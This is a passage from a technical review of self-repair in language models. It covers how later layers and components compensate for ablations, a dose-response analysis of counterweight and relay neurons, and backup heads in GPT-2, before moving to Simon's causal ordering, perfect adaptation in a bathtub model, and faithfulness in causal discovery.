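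MLPs do most of the correcting. Their outputs tend to oppose those of the MLP and attention layers just before them, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to agree. Correction is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary English words. Patrawala and colleagues think this is because the meaning of such tokens depends heavily on context. Correction also increases with the length of the preceding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of layer pairs with a similarity below −0.1 rose by about one for every additional 1,000 tokens of context.

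The scaling experiment is evidence against the possibility that two layers oppose each other merely because both respond to the same earlier input. Changing how much of one layer's output reached the next changed the opposition nearly in proportion. To separate the directions that the next layer cancels from those it strengthens, the researchers used its Jacobian, the matrix J for which a small change Δ in the layer's input changes its output by about JΔ. They then found the eigenvectors of the matrix's symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. For a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the next layer adds λ times the change in that same direction, so 1 + λ times the original change remains in the stream along that direction. If λ is −1, nothing remains, and if λ is 0.5, the change grows by half.

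In 50 cases where the second layer corrected the first, the eigenvalues for the first layer's strongest directions formed a large cluster near −1 and a smaller one near 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, the eigenvalues clustered near zero.

The strongest directions made up only a little over 15% of the variance of the first layer's output. The linear approximation has an error of about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of that output, so it describes small changes better than a complete ablation. The symmetric part of J also leaves out anything that the next layer writes at right angles to the change, so it can't show whether a layer that cancels a signal in one direction could be writing the same information in another.

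Patrawala and colleagues considered whether normalisation might cause the correction. Attention and MLP layers normalise the stream before reading it, so they have no information about its length. They might therefore write too much, and the next layer would have to remove some of it. But Gemma 2 also normalises these layers' outputs, and OLMo 2 normalises only their outputs, yet both models still show strong correction.

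In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. The researchers infer that if the next layer cancels part of any added signal, a weak one may have no effect. They cite earlier work in which effective steering needed up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. In their own experiments, correction began to weaken when they amplified a layer's output far beyond its normal size, so a very strong signal might get through. They suggest steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel, but have not tried it.

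They also suggest a purpose for correction, which they call the propose-and-reject hypothesis. A layer may write several candidate interpretations, and the next layer may use the context to remove the wrong ones. For "202" in the number 1,808,202, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this hypothesis. The eigenvalues show that a layer removes some directions and keeps others, but not that the removed directions stand for wrong interpretations.

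### Iterative inference

A separate question is why a network would repair damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible answer, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the stream contains a rough guess at the output and that each layer's function is to improve it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, traces the idea to research from 2017 and 2018 on networks whose layers, like those of transformers, each add to a running sum.

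If the iterative inference hypothesis is true, self-repair would be unsurprising. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied, and several later heads can copy it. The first of these heads copies the name and marks the task as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and the next capable head copies the name instead. Like other work, *Is One Layer Enough?* lists self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. But using the hypothesis to explain self-repair requires evidence for it other than self-repair.

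Some support comes from the logit lens, a technique that applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after any layer. The resulting predictions generally get closer to the final one in later layers. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running a range of layers repeatedly on the same stream, without retraining, gives modest but consistent gains in accuracy. One would expect this if those layers improve a guess.

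Rushing and Nanda fed a head's output back into its own input and found that some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. Such a head may be detecting that its task is already done. But other heads contributed more, and some did both. In a second experiment, on the name task, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream from the point where the name movers read it, and the backup heads began to copy the name. This is consistent with a shared signal that either group can act on, but the operation amounts to zeroing every component between the two groups, so it is itself a large ablation.

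Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide evidence on both sides. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B working on maths problems, and measured how much each later layer's output changed. In the first half of the network, later layers depended strongly on earlier ones, and most layers tended to erase what was in the residual stream. In the second half, layers depended little on one another and mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. Logit lens readings from these layers showed the prediction settling towards its final form. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same change from erasing to strengthening near the middle of models of different sizes.

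Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the prediction for the current token. Layers may do this by making small adjustments independently of one another, or by correcting the errors left by previous layers. Only error correction would produce self-repair, because a later layer has to respond when an earlier one is missing. The weak dependence they measured fits independent adjustments better. However, their measure covers a layer's whole output vector, and a change that is small overall could still restore much of one token's logit.

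Other evidence suggests that iterative inference applies to only some tasks. The name movers use the output of the S-inhibition heads, so the two have to work in order. Rushing and Nanda point out that such a multi-step process can't easily be repeated at every depth. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

McGrath and colleagues suggest a different reason for self-repair. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can work without it will do better, much as it would under dropout. They call this a conjecture, and none of these studies has tested it.

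Neither idea on its own predicts that self-repair should become weaker in larger models, as it did on the name task. Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation that builds on refinement. With the logit lens, they found that the gap between the names rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller Pythia models, but was greatest at the output in the two largest. Smaller models may overshoot and rely on copy suppression to bring the answer back down, which leaves more suppression to release when a researcher removes the heads that supply the name. In four of the models, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training. The researchers did not change either one, so they can't say whether the overshoot causes the suppression.

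## Do later layers react to the damage, or were they already pushing the other way?

A later component may add more to the right answer after an ablation than before it. One explanation is that the component is a backup, which does nothing until something earlier is missing. Another is that it was already counteracting the earlier component, through a connection that is just as active in the intact network, and the ablation removed what it was counteracting. An ablation doesn't change the weights, so under both explanations the later component computes the same function of its input as before, but they differ on the shape of that function.

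McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two possibilities with toy models. Each has an input u, an early component x that normally equals u, and a later component f. The output is

y = x + f

Suppose an earlier layer contributes x, which is normally u, and a later layer adds f, so the output is x + f. In the model called erasure, f = −x. In the model called self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models, at 0 under erasure and at u under self-repair. It also raises f by u in both.

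Real repair is usually incomplete, so suppose the later component makes up for only 70% of the loss. Let u be 1. With a fixed opposing connection, f = −0.7x. With a switch, f is 0 when x is 1 and 0.7 otherwise.

| | Intact (x = 1) | Half strength (x = 0.5) | Removed (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opposition: later component | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Fixed opposition: output | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Switch: later component | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
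| Switch: output | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Removing x lowers the output by 0.3 in both models, and the later component rises by 0.7 in both. A researcher who looks only at these changes can't tell the models apart. But the later component's contribution in the intact network is −0.7 in one and 0 in the other. At half strength, the output halves in one and rises above its original value in the other. (A less sensitive switch might still be off at half strength, and the output would then be 0.5.)

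McGrath and colleagues saw both patterns in the Chinchilla model, the first in the late MLPs' weaker erasure and the second in the Hydra effect. The later layers' response was also roughly proportional to what the ablated layer had contributed. This doesn't rule out a switch, because each data point is a full ablation on a different prompt. In the toy models, a different prompt means a different u, and full removal raises the later component by 0.7u in both models, so both would show the same proportionality. To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the signal gradually on a single prompt.

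### Changing a signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a fixed connection that is already active before any ablation. They argue that earlier studies missed it because those studies compared only the intact network with a fully ablated one.

They used pairs of prompts from their true-or-false task. Each pair had a true statement from a public collection of facts and a false version they made by swapping one detail for another of the same kind. They kept only the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs per model. They use "the core" to mean the one or two neurons that carry just over half of each model's verdict.

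Take one pair and one core neuron. Let a be the neuron's activation on the statement under study and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher sets the activation to some value v, the dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged (v = a). At a dose of 0, the neuron is at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1, it has the value it takes on the partner. A dose of λ moves the neuron by (1 − λ)/2 times the natural difference between the statements.

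With this scale, one can work out what an ordinary ablation does. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting the activation to zero gives

λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2

Zero ablation here moves the neuron past the value it has on the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is 2, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +2. The ablation therefore reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and exaggerates it on the false one, rather than removing it.

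Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal. With equal numbers of true and false statements in the reference set, its dose averages about 0, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If the two activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the average over all statements is 2.2, the dose on the first statement is 2. The dose becomes more extreme as the difference within a pair shrinks, and Ahmad and colleagues found values as large as 5.1. Under resample ablation, a replacement from a statement with the same truth value gives a dose near 1, so almost nothing changes, while one from a statement with the opposite truth value gives a dose near −1. The average over many replacements can then look like removal even though hardly any run removed the signal.

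Ahmad and colleagues argue from their formula that uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair, but they did not repeat the earlier experiments with controlled doses.

### Measuring a later component inside the altered network

Ahmad and colleagues next examined what later components do at each dose. They studied single neurons and other single directions in the weights, each of which writes a fixed vector scaled by one activation. For each direction, they nested one intervention inside another.

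The outer intervention sets the core to a chosen dose. If a core neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, a dose of 0.5 changes these to 2.5 and 1.5, and a dose of 0 changes both to 2. The inner intervention keeps the core at that dose and replaces the later direction's activation with its activation on the partner statement, whose core is set to the same dose. The direction's contribution, E, is the amount by which this replacement lowers the margin for the right verdict. The direction supports that verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative.

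The core has the same value before and after the inner swap, so its own effect on the margin cancels. Everything after the direction can still respond, so E is a total effect. E also depends on how the direction's activation differs between the two statements. If a direction became equally active on both statements after the core changed, its E would be zero, however much it wrote.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that E follows a straight line:

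E(λ) = own + γλ

At a dose of 0, the core gives later directions the same input on both statements, so whatever a direction still contributes must come from information that reached it by another route. This contribution is *own*. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the direction, and with what sign. In the intact network, where the dose λ is 1, the direction contributes *own* + γ.

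Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. They call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on and contributes less when the signal weakens. The fixed opposition in the table above has own = 0 and γ = −0.7, and no straight line fits the switch.

A late neuron in Qwen is an example of a strong counterweight. In the intact model, it lowered the margin for the right verdict by about 2.9. When the core took its value from the opposite statement, the neuron lowered the margin by only 0.5. The fitted line has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16, so with the core at the midpoint, the neuron should still lower the margin by about 1.8.

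### How straight are the lines?

Across the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, 81 of the chosen directions come after the core and can respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and found that 68 of them had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

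The count of 68 concerns only whether a direction responds to the core, and a component that switched on abruptly could also have a nonzero slope. To test the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fixed the lines before running two new doses, 0.5 and −0.5. They scored the lines' predictions by out-of-sample R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than an average. R² was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. The median error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied. This suggests that most of these directions respond before the signal disappears. Patrawala and colleagues found a similarly gradual response between neighbouring layers.

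However, the new doses lie between those used for the fit, so many smooth curves would predict them well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the single line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it changed the typical slope by at most 2.5%.

Any smooth function looks nearly straight over a short enough range, so a switch that turns on gradually might pass the same test. Averaging could hide an abrupt switch too, because each measurement is a mean over hundreds of pairs. If a direction switched on at a different dose for each pair, its average contribution would still rise gradually.

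Ahmad and colleagues claim the straight line only for doses from −1 to 1, the range between the two natural activations. Below −1, only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. The Qwen neuron left its line, which predicts a contribution of 1.7 at a dose of −3, where the measured value was about 3.1. At −7, the line predicts 6.3, but the measured value was about 4.4. Ordinary ablations often give doses outside the −1 to 1 range, so we can't rely on the law to predict their effects.

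As the dose fell, the counterweight with the steepest slope in each model stopped opposing the right verdict and began to support it. The switch had happened by a dose of −1 in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, though only barely in Mistral, and between −1 and −3 in Qwen. In every case the core was already past the midpoint and pushing towards the wrong answer, so the counterweight was still opposing the core, even though the switch looks like a backup taking over. An ordinary ablation gives the core the same value on both statements, so the two statements receive equal and opposite doses. Ahmad and colleagues derive that, if the line holds, the core's influence on E then cancels and only own remains, whichever value the ablation uses.

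All four counterweights have a negative own value. According to the law, deleting the core's signal would therefore make these directions push against the verdict less, but not push toward it. Removing the input to an erasure neuron has the same effect.

### Is the connection in the weights?

Ahmad and colleagues also looked for the connection without running the model. They measured how closely the vector that the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights each later direction uses to read the stream. To judge how unusual this alignment was, they compared it with that of 2,000 random units in the same layer. Directions with stronger alignment tended to have steeper slopes. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma, where 1 means identical rankings.

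This is good evidence that the slopes reflect the trained network's wiring and not just the experimental setup. The same directions also responded in the models before instruction tuning, which supports this interpretation. But a switch would also need weights that read the core's output, so alignment can't show whether the response is gradual or abrupt. It also doesn't predict whether a direction will be a counterweight or a relay. Alignment tracks the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope.

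The choice of directions limits the conclusion further. Before running any doses, Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights for directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "illusion". Choosing in advance kept them from selecting directions that had already shown a response. But directions with such readable vocabulary may not be typical, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't estimate how common each is in a whole network. In Qwen alone, the search marked 6,310 directions, while the fits cover 16.

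All of these results also come from one true-or-false task, read at a single token. Within that task, Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the verdict in a very different way, by applying a learned change at every layer. They took 31 directions that were silent or opposing in the intact models and compared their responses to this change, to the swap of the core, and to both together. Fifteen of them came to support the right verdict in all three cases. So the response is not limited to swapping the core, but for about half of the directions it depends on the kind of disturbance.

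### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues ran a test in GPT-2 small on components that other researchers had chosen. They paired each sentence of the name task with a copy with the two names swapped. They used two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Ten other heads from the published circuit, including L10H7, are in later layers.

Seven of these ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the seven was the third name mover. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Two heads hardly responded. The last, L11H10, which also suppresses copying, had a curved response that at first seemed not to follow the law. The response became almost straight when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, because L10H7 had also been responding to the name movers and much of their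 influence on L11H10 came through L10H7.

From these slopes, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup in GPT-2 small comes from releasing a connection that was already active in the intact model. The slopes do show that the heads respond gradually. But a negative slope doesn't show that a head opposed the right answer in the intact model, because that also depends on the value of *own*. Gong and colleagues measured a contribution of 0.57 in favour of the right name in the intact model, so the documented backup heads, as a group, were not opposing it.

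Individual heads differ a great deal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap between the names fell, both before and after ablating the name movers. L10H2 went from having almost no effect (0.05) to supporting the answer (0.31). L11H2 (−0.36 to 0.24) and L10H7 (−1.25 to 0.27) went from opposing the answer to supporting it.

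Three other documented backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, changed by no more than 0.02. All three behave much like name movers in the intact model, which may be why they looked like natural substitutes. L11H2 and L10H2 also had the steepest slopes of the backups in the dose experiment, so two different methods agree on which backups respond most. The results don't support a single description of how all the backups behave in the intact model.

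Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a component's slope is fixed. Inserting the normal output of the name mover L9H9 into a run on the sentence with unrelated names raised the gap between the original two names by 2.58, but replacing that output in the normal run lowered the gap by only 0.29. If the later layers were a fixed linear function of the residual stream, the two changes would be equal in size, because they would cancel the same share of the signal both times.

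One likely reason for the difference is that copy suppression acts only on names that have already appeared in the prompt, and the sentence with unrelated names does not contain the right name. The opposition depends on the prompt as well as on the signal being opposed.

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved L9H9's output from one value to the other in steps, the difference between its effects in the two sentences grew roughly in proportion to how far they had moved it. Five other heads showed the same pattern. So a response can be nearly linear in the size of the change and still have a different slope on another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues describe γ as a fixed coefficient, but their experiments establish it only as an average over one set of prompts.

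### A backup that is also a fixed connection

The law allows a component to contribute nothing in the intact network. If own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7, the contribution is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 at a dose of 1, 0.35 at a dose of 0.5, and 0.7 at a dose of 0. Most researchers would call this component a dormant backup, because ablating it in the intact network would have no effect, but it would supply 0.7 after the loss of the core.

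It has no switch, though, and the connection from the core is always active. In the intact network, the core's influence of −0.7 cancels a contribution of 0.7 that depends on other information. If the core supplies 1, the output is 1 when the network is intact, 0.85 when the core is at half strength, and 0.7 when the core is removed. Removal therefore lowers the output by 0.3, as in both toy models.

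A neuron in Mistral that promotes words such as "incorrect" and "wrong" is very close to this case. Its fitted values are own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its predicted contribution is only 0.002 in the intact model and rises to 0.095 at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues count this neuron among the counterweights, although it barely opposed the verdict before the intervention.

Gong and colleagues look for dormant backups by removing components together, and these backups can fit the same description. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, and the output is equally insensitive to small changes in either.

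A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let s be the strength of the main component's signal, b the backup's activation, and

output = s + b(1 − s)

The backup contributes b − bs to the output, which is a straight line in the signal s. When s is 1, this contribution is zero, so changing b has no effect. When s is 0, the output is b. If b is 0.7, the line has an intercept (own) of 0.7 and a slope (γ) of −0.7. The same component can be both a "dormant backup", which describes its contribution in the intact network, and a "fixed connection", which describes how that contribution changes with the signal.

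A component would be a switch in the stricter sense if both its contribution and its slope were close to zero in the intact network. Weakening the core slightly would then leave the component unchanged, and only a larger loss would activate it. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their results don't rule it out. The smallest change in their experiments moves the core a quarter of the way to its value on the opposite prompt. Finding a switch that turns on before that point would take much smaller steps, measured on single prompts so that averaging doesn't hide the jump.

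## How does causal ordering describe a system that returns to its old output?

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon asked where the direction of causation comes from in a theory made up of equations. The equation y = 2x can also be written as x = y/2, and neither form shows whether changing x would change y or the other way round. In a structural causal model, the researcher decides in advance which variable each equation determines. Simon wanted to derive the direction instead. The economist LeRoy guesses that most economists have not taken to causal graphs because they are uncomfortable with the question of where the graphs' arrows come from.

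Simon's method, causal ordering, is especially informative about systems that respond to a lasting change and then return to their old output, because the direction of causation in these systems can depend on how long one waits.

### Getting a direction out of symmetric equations

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) explains the idea with the gas law, PV = kT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas (k is a constant). The law alone does not set the direction of causation, which depends on what the surroundings fix. If the gas is in a sealed, rigid container in a heat bath, the container fixes V and the bath fixes T, and the law then gives P. Temperature and volume therefore cause pressure. If the gas is instead under a movable piston that keeps the pressure constant, P and T are determined first, and the law then gives V, so temperature and pressure cause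 volume.

Causal ordering therefore relies on assumptions about which variables are determined outside the model, and works out what those assumptions imply across a set of equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of a thermometer whose reading equals the temperature of the room. If both quantities are unknowns inside the model, the single equation can't determine them both, and no causal direction follows. If the researcher assumes that the temperature is determined outside the model, then the temperature causes the reading.

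Simon's own procedure looks for the smallest set of equations that contains as many unknowns as equations, solves it, removes it and repeats. There is a faster version, which Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, give in roughly these steps:

1. Match each equation with one unknown that appears in it, so that every equation and every unknown belongs to exactly one pair.
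2. Draw an arrow from each equation to its matched variable, and an arrow to the equation from every other variable in it.
3. Wherever arrows run in a circle, put everything on the circle into one group. Put each remaining equation in a group with its matched variable.
4. Draw an arrow from a variable to every other group whose equations contain it. These arrows never form a circle, so they give an order in which to solve the groups.

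The equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 form a single group. Neither gives a value alone, but together they give x = 2 and y = 1. We can match them with the variables in two ways, and the arrows form a cycle in both. Blom and colleagues prove that every matching leads to the same final graph, which is also the graph that Simon's procedure produces.

The algorithm uses only the list of variables in each equation, not the equation's form or numbers. The result describes causes only if each group's equations have exactly one solution for the group's variables.

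### A bathtub with the drain open

Yumi Iwasaki and Simon applied the method in 1994 to a bathtub with a running faucet and an open drain. The model has five variables: the drain size K, the inflow from the faucet I, the water level D, the water pressure at the drain P and the outflow O. With most constants set to 1, the equations for a tub that has settled are

drain: K = 2

faucet: I = 10

pressure: P = D

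outflow: O = K × P

balance: O = I

The level changes at the rate I − O. It is steady only when this rate is zero, which gives the balance equation.

The drain equation contains only K, and the faucet equation contains only I, so these two pairs are fixed. The balance equation contains I and O, and since I already has a partner, it goes with O. The outflow equation contains K, P and O, of which only P is left. The pressure equation goes with D. No arrows run in a circle, and the order is

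I → O → P → D, with K → P

In the settled tub, the equation for the outflow determines the pressure. One would solve for the numbers in this order, though it looks backwards. The outflow must equal the inflow, which is 10. With a drain of size 2, an outflow of 10 requires a pressure of 5, which requires a level of 5.

Now widen the drain to 4. The level is still 5, so the outflow jumps from 10 to 4 × 5 = 20. Water leaves twice as fast as it arrives, and the level sinks. As it sinks, the pressure falls and the outflow slows. The process stops when the outflow is back at 10, which happens at a level of 2.5. If a surplus inflow of 1 would raise the level by 1 per minute, the outflow after t minutes is

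O(t) = 10 + 10e^(−4t)

This is 20 at the start, about 11.4 after half a minute and about 10.2 after a full minute.

The ordering for the settled tub predicts the end of this process correctly, because no path of arrows leads from K to O. It leaves out the surge. To describe the surge, one replaces the balance equation with the rate of change, I − O, and treats the level at any moment as given. The order then becomes

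D → P → O, with K → O

which is what most people would have said to begin with. Iwasaki (1988), in *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure*, extended Simon's method to such mixtures, in which some equations describe change and others describe quantities that have already settled, because the results fit people's causal intuitions better.

Weinberger sees no conflict between the two orderings. The outflow one minute after the drain changes and the outflow ten minutes after are different variables, and the drain can affect the first without affecting the second. The level is a starting point in the short-run ordering but the last variable to be determined in the long-run one. In *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, Weinberger argues more generally that the time scale can affect which variables count as coming from outside a model.

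In a further experiment, someone widens the drain to 4 and adds water with a hose to keep the level at 5. The outflow is then 4 × 5 = 20 and stays there, with the hose supplying the extra 10. The outflow no longer has to equal the inflow from the faucet, so D = 5 replaces the balance equation. Running the algorithm on the new set of equations gives D → P → O with K → O, so the drain now has a lasting effect on the outflow.

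In Pearl's terms, the drain has a direct effect of 10 on the outflow when the level stays at its old value, and a lasting total effect of zero.

### Perfect adaptation

Blom and Mooij call this behaviour perfect adaptation. A variable adapts perfectly to a lasting change if it responds at first and then returns exactly to its old value while the change is still in place. The last condition separates perfect adaptation from ordinary stability. If someone empties a bucket into the tub and raises the level from 5 to 6, the outflow rises to 12 and then returns to 10, but this is ordinary stability because the tub is back to how it was before. A widened drain is still wide when the outflow returns to 10.

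A variable adapts to some changes and not to others. The outflow returns to 10 after any change to the drain, but if the faucet's flow rises to 12, the outflow settles at 12. The level does not adapt to the drain. Its permanent fall from 5 to 2.5 brings the outflow back to 10.

The outflow returns exactly to its old value without any tuning. The settled level is I/K, so the settled outflow is K × I/K = I for any drain size. This happens because the rate of change of the level, I − O, has no separate term for the level itself. Suppose water also evaporates at half the level per minute. The rate of change becomes I − O − 0.5D, and the settled level is 10/(K + 0.5). The outflow is then 8 with a drain of 2 and about 8.9 with a drain of 4, so changing the drain size now has a lasting effect on the outflow.

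The ordering changes too. The level now appears in the balance equation, so the outflow, pressure and level have to be solved as one group, and K has an arrow into that group. The graph is the same however slow the evaporation is. If only a hundredth of the level evaporated per minute, doubling the drain would change the settled outflow by just 0.025. Causal ordering shows whether there is a lasting effect, but not how large it is.

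Blom and Mooij use the comparison between time scales to test mathematical models for perfect adaptation without simulation. They derive one causal ordering from the equations that describe how the system changes and another from the equations that describe the settled system. If a path leads from an input to a variable in the first ordering but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly to that input. The test assumes that a path in the first ordering means the variable responds temporarily to the input. They expect this to hold for most systems but have not proved it.

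They apply the test to a model of a viral infection, in which the immune response grows at a rate proportional to (a × infected cells − d), where a measures how strongly infected cells activate the response and d how fast it decays. The response can hold steady without dying out only when the number of infected cells is d/a. In their simulation a was 0.1 and d was 0.25, so the number had to settle at 2.5. When they changed how fast the body produces new cells for the virus to infect, the number of infected cells changed and then returned to 2.5. The strength of the immune response settled at a new value, as the water level does in the tub.

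The test can miss cases, because the algorithm uses only which variables appear where. In a model of a basic enzyme reaction, the enzyme binds a raw material to form a complex, which then releases the product. The amount of product adapts perfectly to a change in the binding rate, but the ordering of the original equations contains a path from the binding rate to the product. Write S for the raw material, E for free enzyme and C for the complex. The settled equations for S and C are

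k₀ − k₁SE + k₋₁C = 0

k₁SE − (k₋₁ + k₂)C = 0

where k₁ is the binding rate, k₋₁ the rate at which the complex falls apart again, k₀ the supply of raw material and k₂ the rate at which the complex turns into product. Adding the two equations gives k₀ − k₂C = 0, which no longer contains k₁. If one runs the algorithm with this equation in place of the second, the path disappears. A path in a causal ordering graph therefore means that there may be an effect, while the absence of a path is a firm prediction.

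### One graph for interventions and another for statistics

Researchers often read a graph's arrows as predictions about interventions and use the same graph to predict which variables will be statistically independent in data. This usually works for systems without loops. Blom and colleagues show that it fails for the bathtub, so they use two graphs.

The causal ordering graph contains the equations as well as the variables. Changing an equation, for example by altering one of its constants, can have a lasting effect only on variables that a path of arrows connects to that equation. The Markov ordering graph contains only the variables, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first points to the group containing the second in the causal ordering graph. For the bathtub, the Markov ordering graph is the chain I → O → P → D, with an additional arrow K → P.

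The Markov ordering graph describes what one would find in a large collection of settled tubs with different faucets and drains. Tubs with large drains would have the same outflow on average as tubs with small ones, so drain size and outflow are independent. Drain size and level are related, but only through the pressure, so among tubs with the same pressure, knowing the drain size doesn't help predict the level.

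The same graph is ambiguous as a guide to interventions. Whether an intervention on the level affects anything else depends on how one changes the level, even though the level has no outgoing arrows. The table gives settled values for the tub with a faucet flow of 10 and, except in the second row, a drain of size 2.

| Change | Outflow | Pressure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Drain widened to 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
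| Gravity halved | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Gravity reduced until the level is 6 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Hose holds the level at 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Rain adds 2 to the inflow | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Weaker gravity changes the pressure equation, because the same depth of water presses less on the drain. The outflow still has to equal the inflow, so the water level rises and the pressure returns to 5. Adding water with a hose changes the balance equation. Either intervention can raise the level to 6, but only the hose changes the outflow.

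Blom and Mooij use the example of rain, which acts on the equation for the rate of change of the level. In the causal ordering graph, the balance equation is in a group with the outflow, and the path from there runs through O, P and D, all of which change. Following the arrows out of D would not reveal these effects, because D has no outgoing arrows.

Iwasaki and Simon called the graph without equations "the causal graph". Blom and colleagues consider this a misnomer, because the graph doesn't show which experiment corresponds to an intervention on one of its variables. Their own graph covers only changes to single equations and interventions that replace all the equations of a group and fix that group's variables. The hose replaces the balance equation but fixes the level, which belongs to a different group, so to predict its effects one has to replace the equation first and then run the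 algorithm again. Researchers still disagree about whether a model with this limitation counts as causal.

### Faithfulness

Much of the interest in these graphs comes from causal discovery, the attempt to work out causes from statistical patterns. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, sets out the two main assumptions of causal discovery. The causal Markov condition implies that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. Faithfulness is the reverse assumption that variables independent in the data have no causal connection. The general versions of both also cover independence among cases that share the value of a third variable.

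Without faithfulness, data would rule out very little. A graph that connects every variable to every other implies no independencies, so no data could rule it out under the Markov condition alone.

In the usual counterexample to faithfulness, two effects cancel. Exercise burns calories, but it also makes people hungry. If someone burns 300 calories on a run and then eats exactly 300 more than usual, the run has no net effect on their calorie balance. Defenders of faithfulness reply that such an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, because a direct effect α and an indirect effect βγ cancel only when α = −βγ, which is false for almost all values of α, β and γ.

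That defence doesn't help with the bathtub. Its outflow returns to 10 whether the drain is 3, 4 or 7.31, because the water level keeps changing until outflow equals inflow again. Weinberger argues that self-regulating systems are so common that failures of faithfulness must be widespread.

Weinberger also argues that they do little harm, provided that researchers use each model at its own time scale. Someone who infers from settled tubs that the drain doesn't affect the outflow is right about settled tubs, but would be wrong to apply the result to the first minute. This is a good answer for a researcher who has both models, but it is less reassuring for one who has only data from the settled system, because those data don't show that the outflow would respond to the drain if somebody held the level fixed.

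Adaptation can also lead an algorithm to draw arrows in an unexpected direction. In the settled tubs, drain size and outflow are independent, and each is related to the pressure. Among tubs with the same pressure, a larger drain lets out more water, so drain size and outflow are related. Causal discovery algorithms treat this pattern as a sign of two separate causes with a common effect, so they draw arrows from drain size and outflow to pressure. The arrow from outflow to pressure is unexpected because the pressure pushes the water out. In work published in 2005, Denver Dash simulated bathtubs until they settled and gave the values to a standard algorithm. The algorithm returned the Markov ordering graph, which Dash interpreted as the causal graph.

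Whether to call this a failure of faithfulness is debatable. Blom and colleagues point out that the settled data match the Markov ordering graph exactly, with no unexplained independence. The data are unfaithful only to the graph of how the water moves while the tub is settling. On this view, the algorithm worked correctly, and the error is reading its arrows as the short-run mechanism.

The simplest way to detect adaptation is to change an input and record the system over time. If only settled values are available, the experimenter has to know which variable's rate of change the intervention acts on. Blom and Mooij prove that, under assumptions similar to those of their first test, the system adapts if either this variable settles at its old value or the intervention changes a variable that does not come after it in the Markov ordering graph. Rain on the bathtub gives the second result,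 since it acts on the rate of change of the level but changes the outflow, which does not come after the level in the graph.

### Reversed arrows in a protein pathway

Blom and Mooij looked for the same effect in a system that biologists have studied for decades, in which four proteins pass signals along inside cells. Active RAS activates RAF, which then activates MEK, which then activates ERK. In their model, which they adapted from an earlier one, active ERK also slows the activation of RAS, forming a feedback loop.

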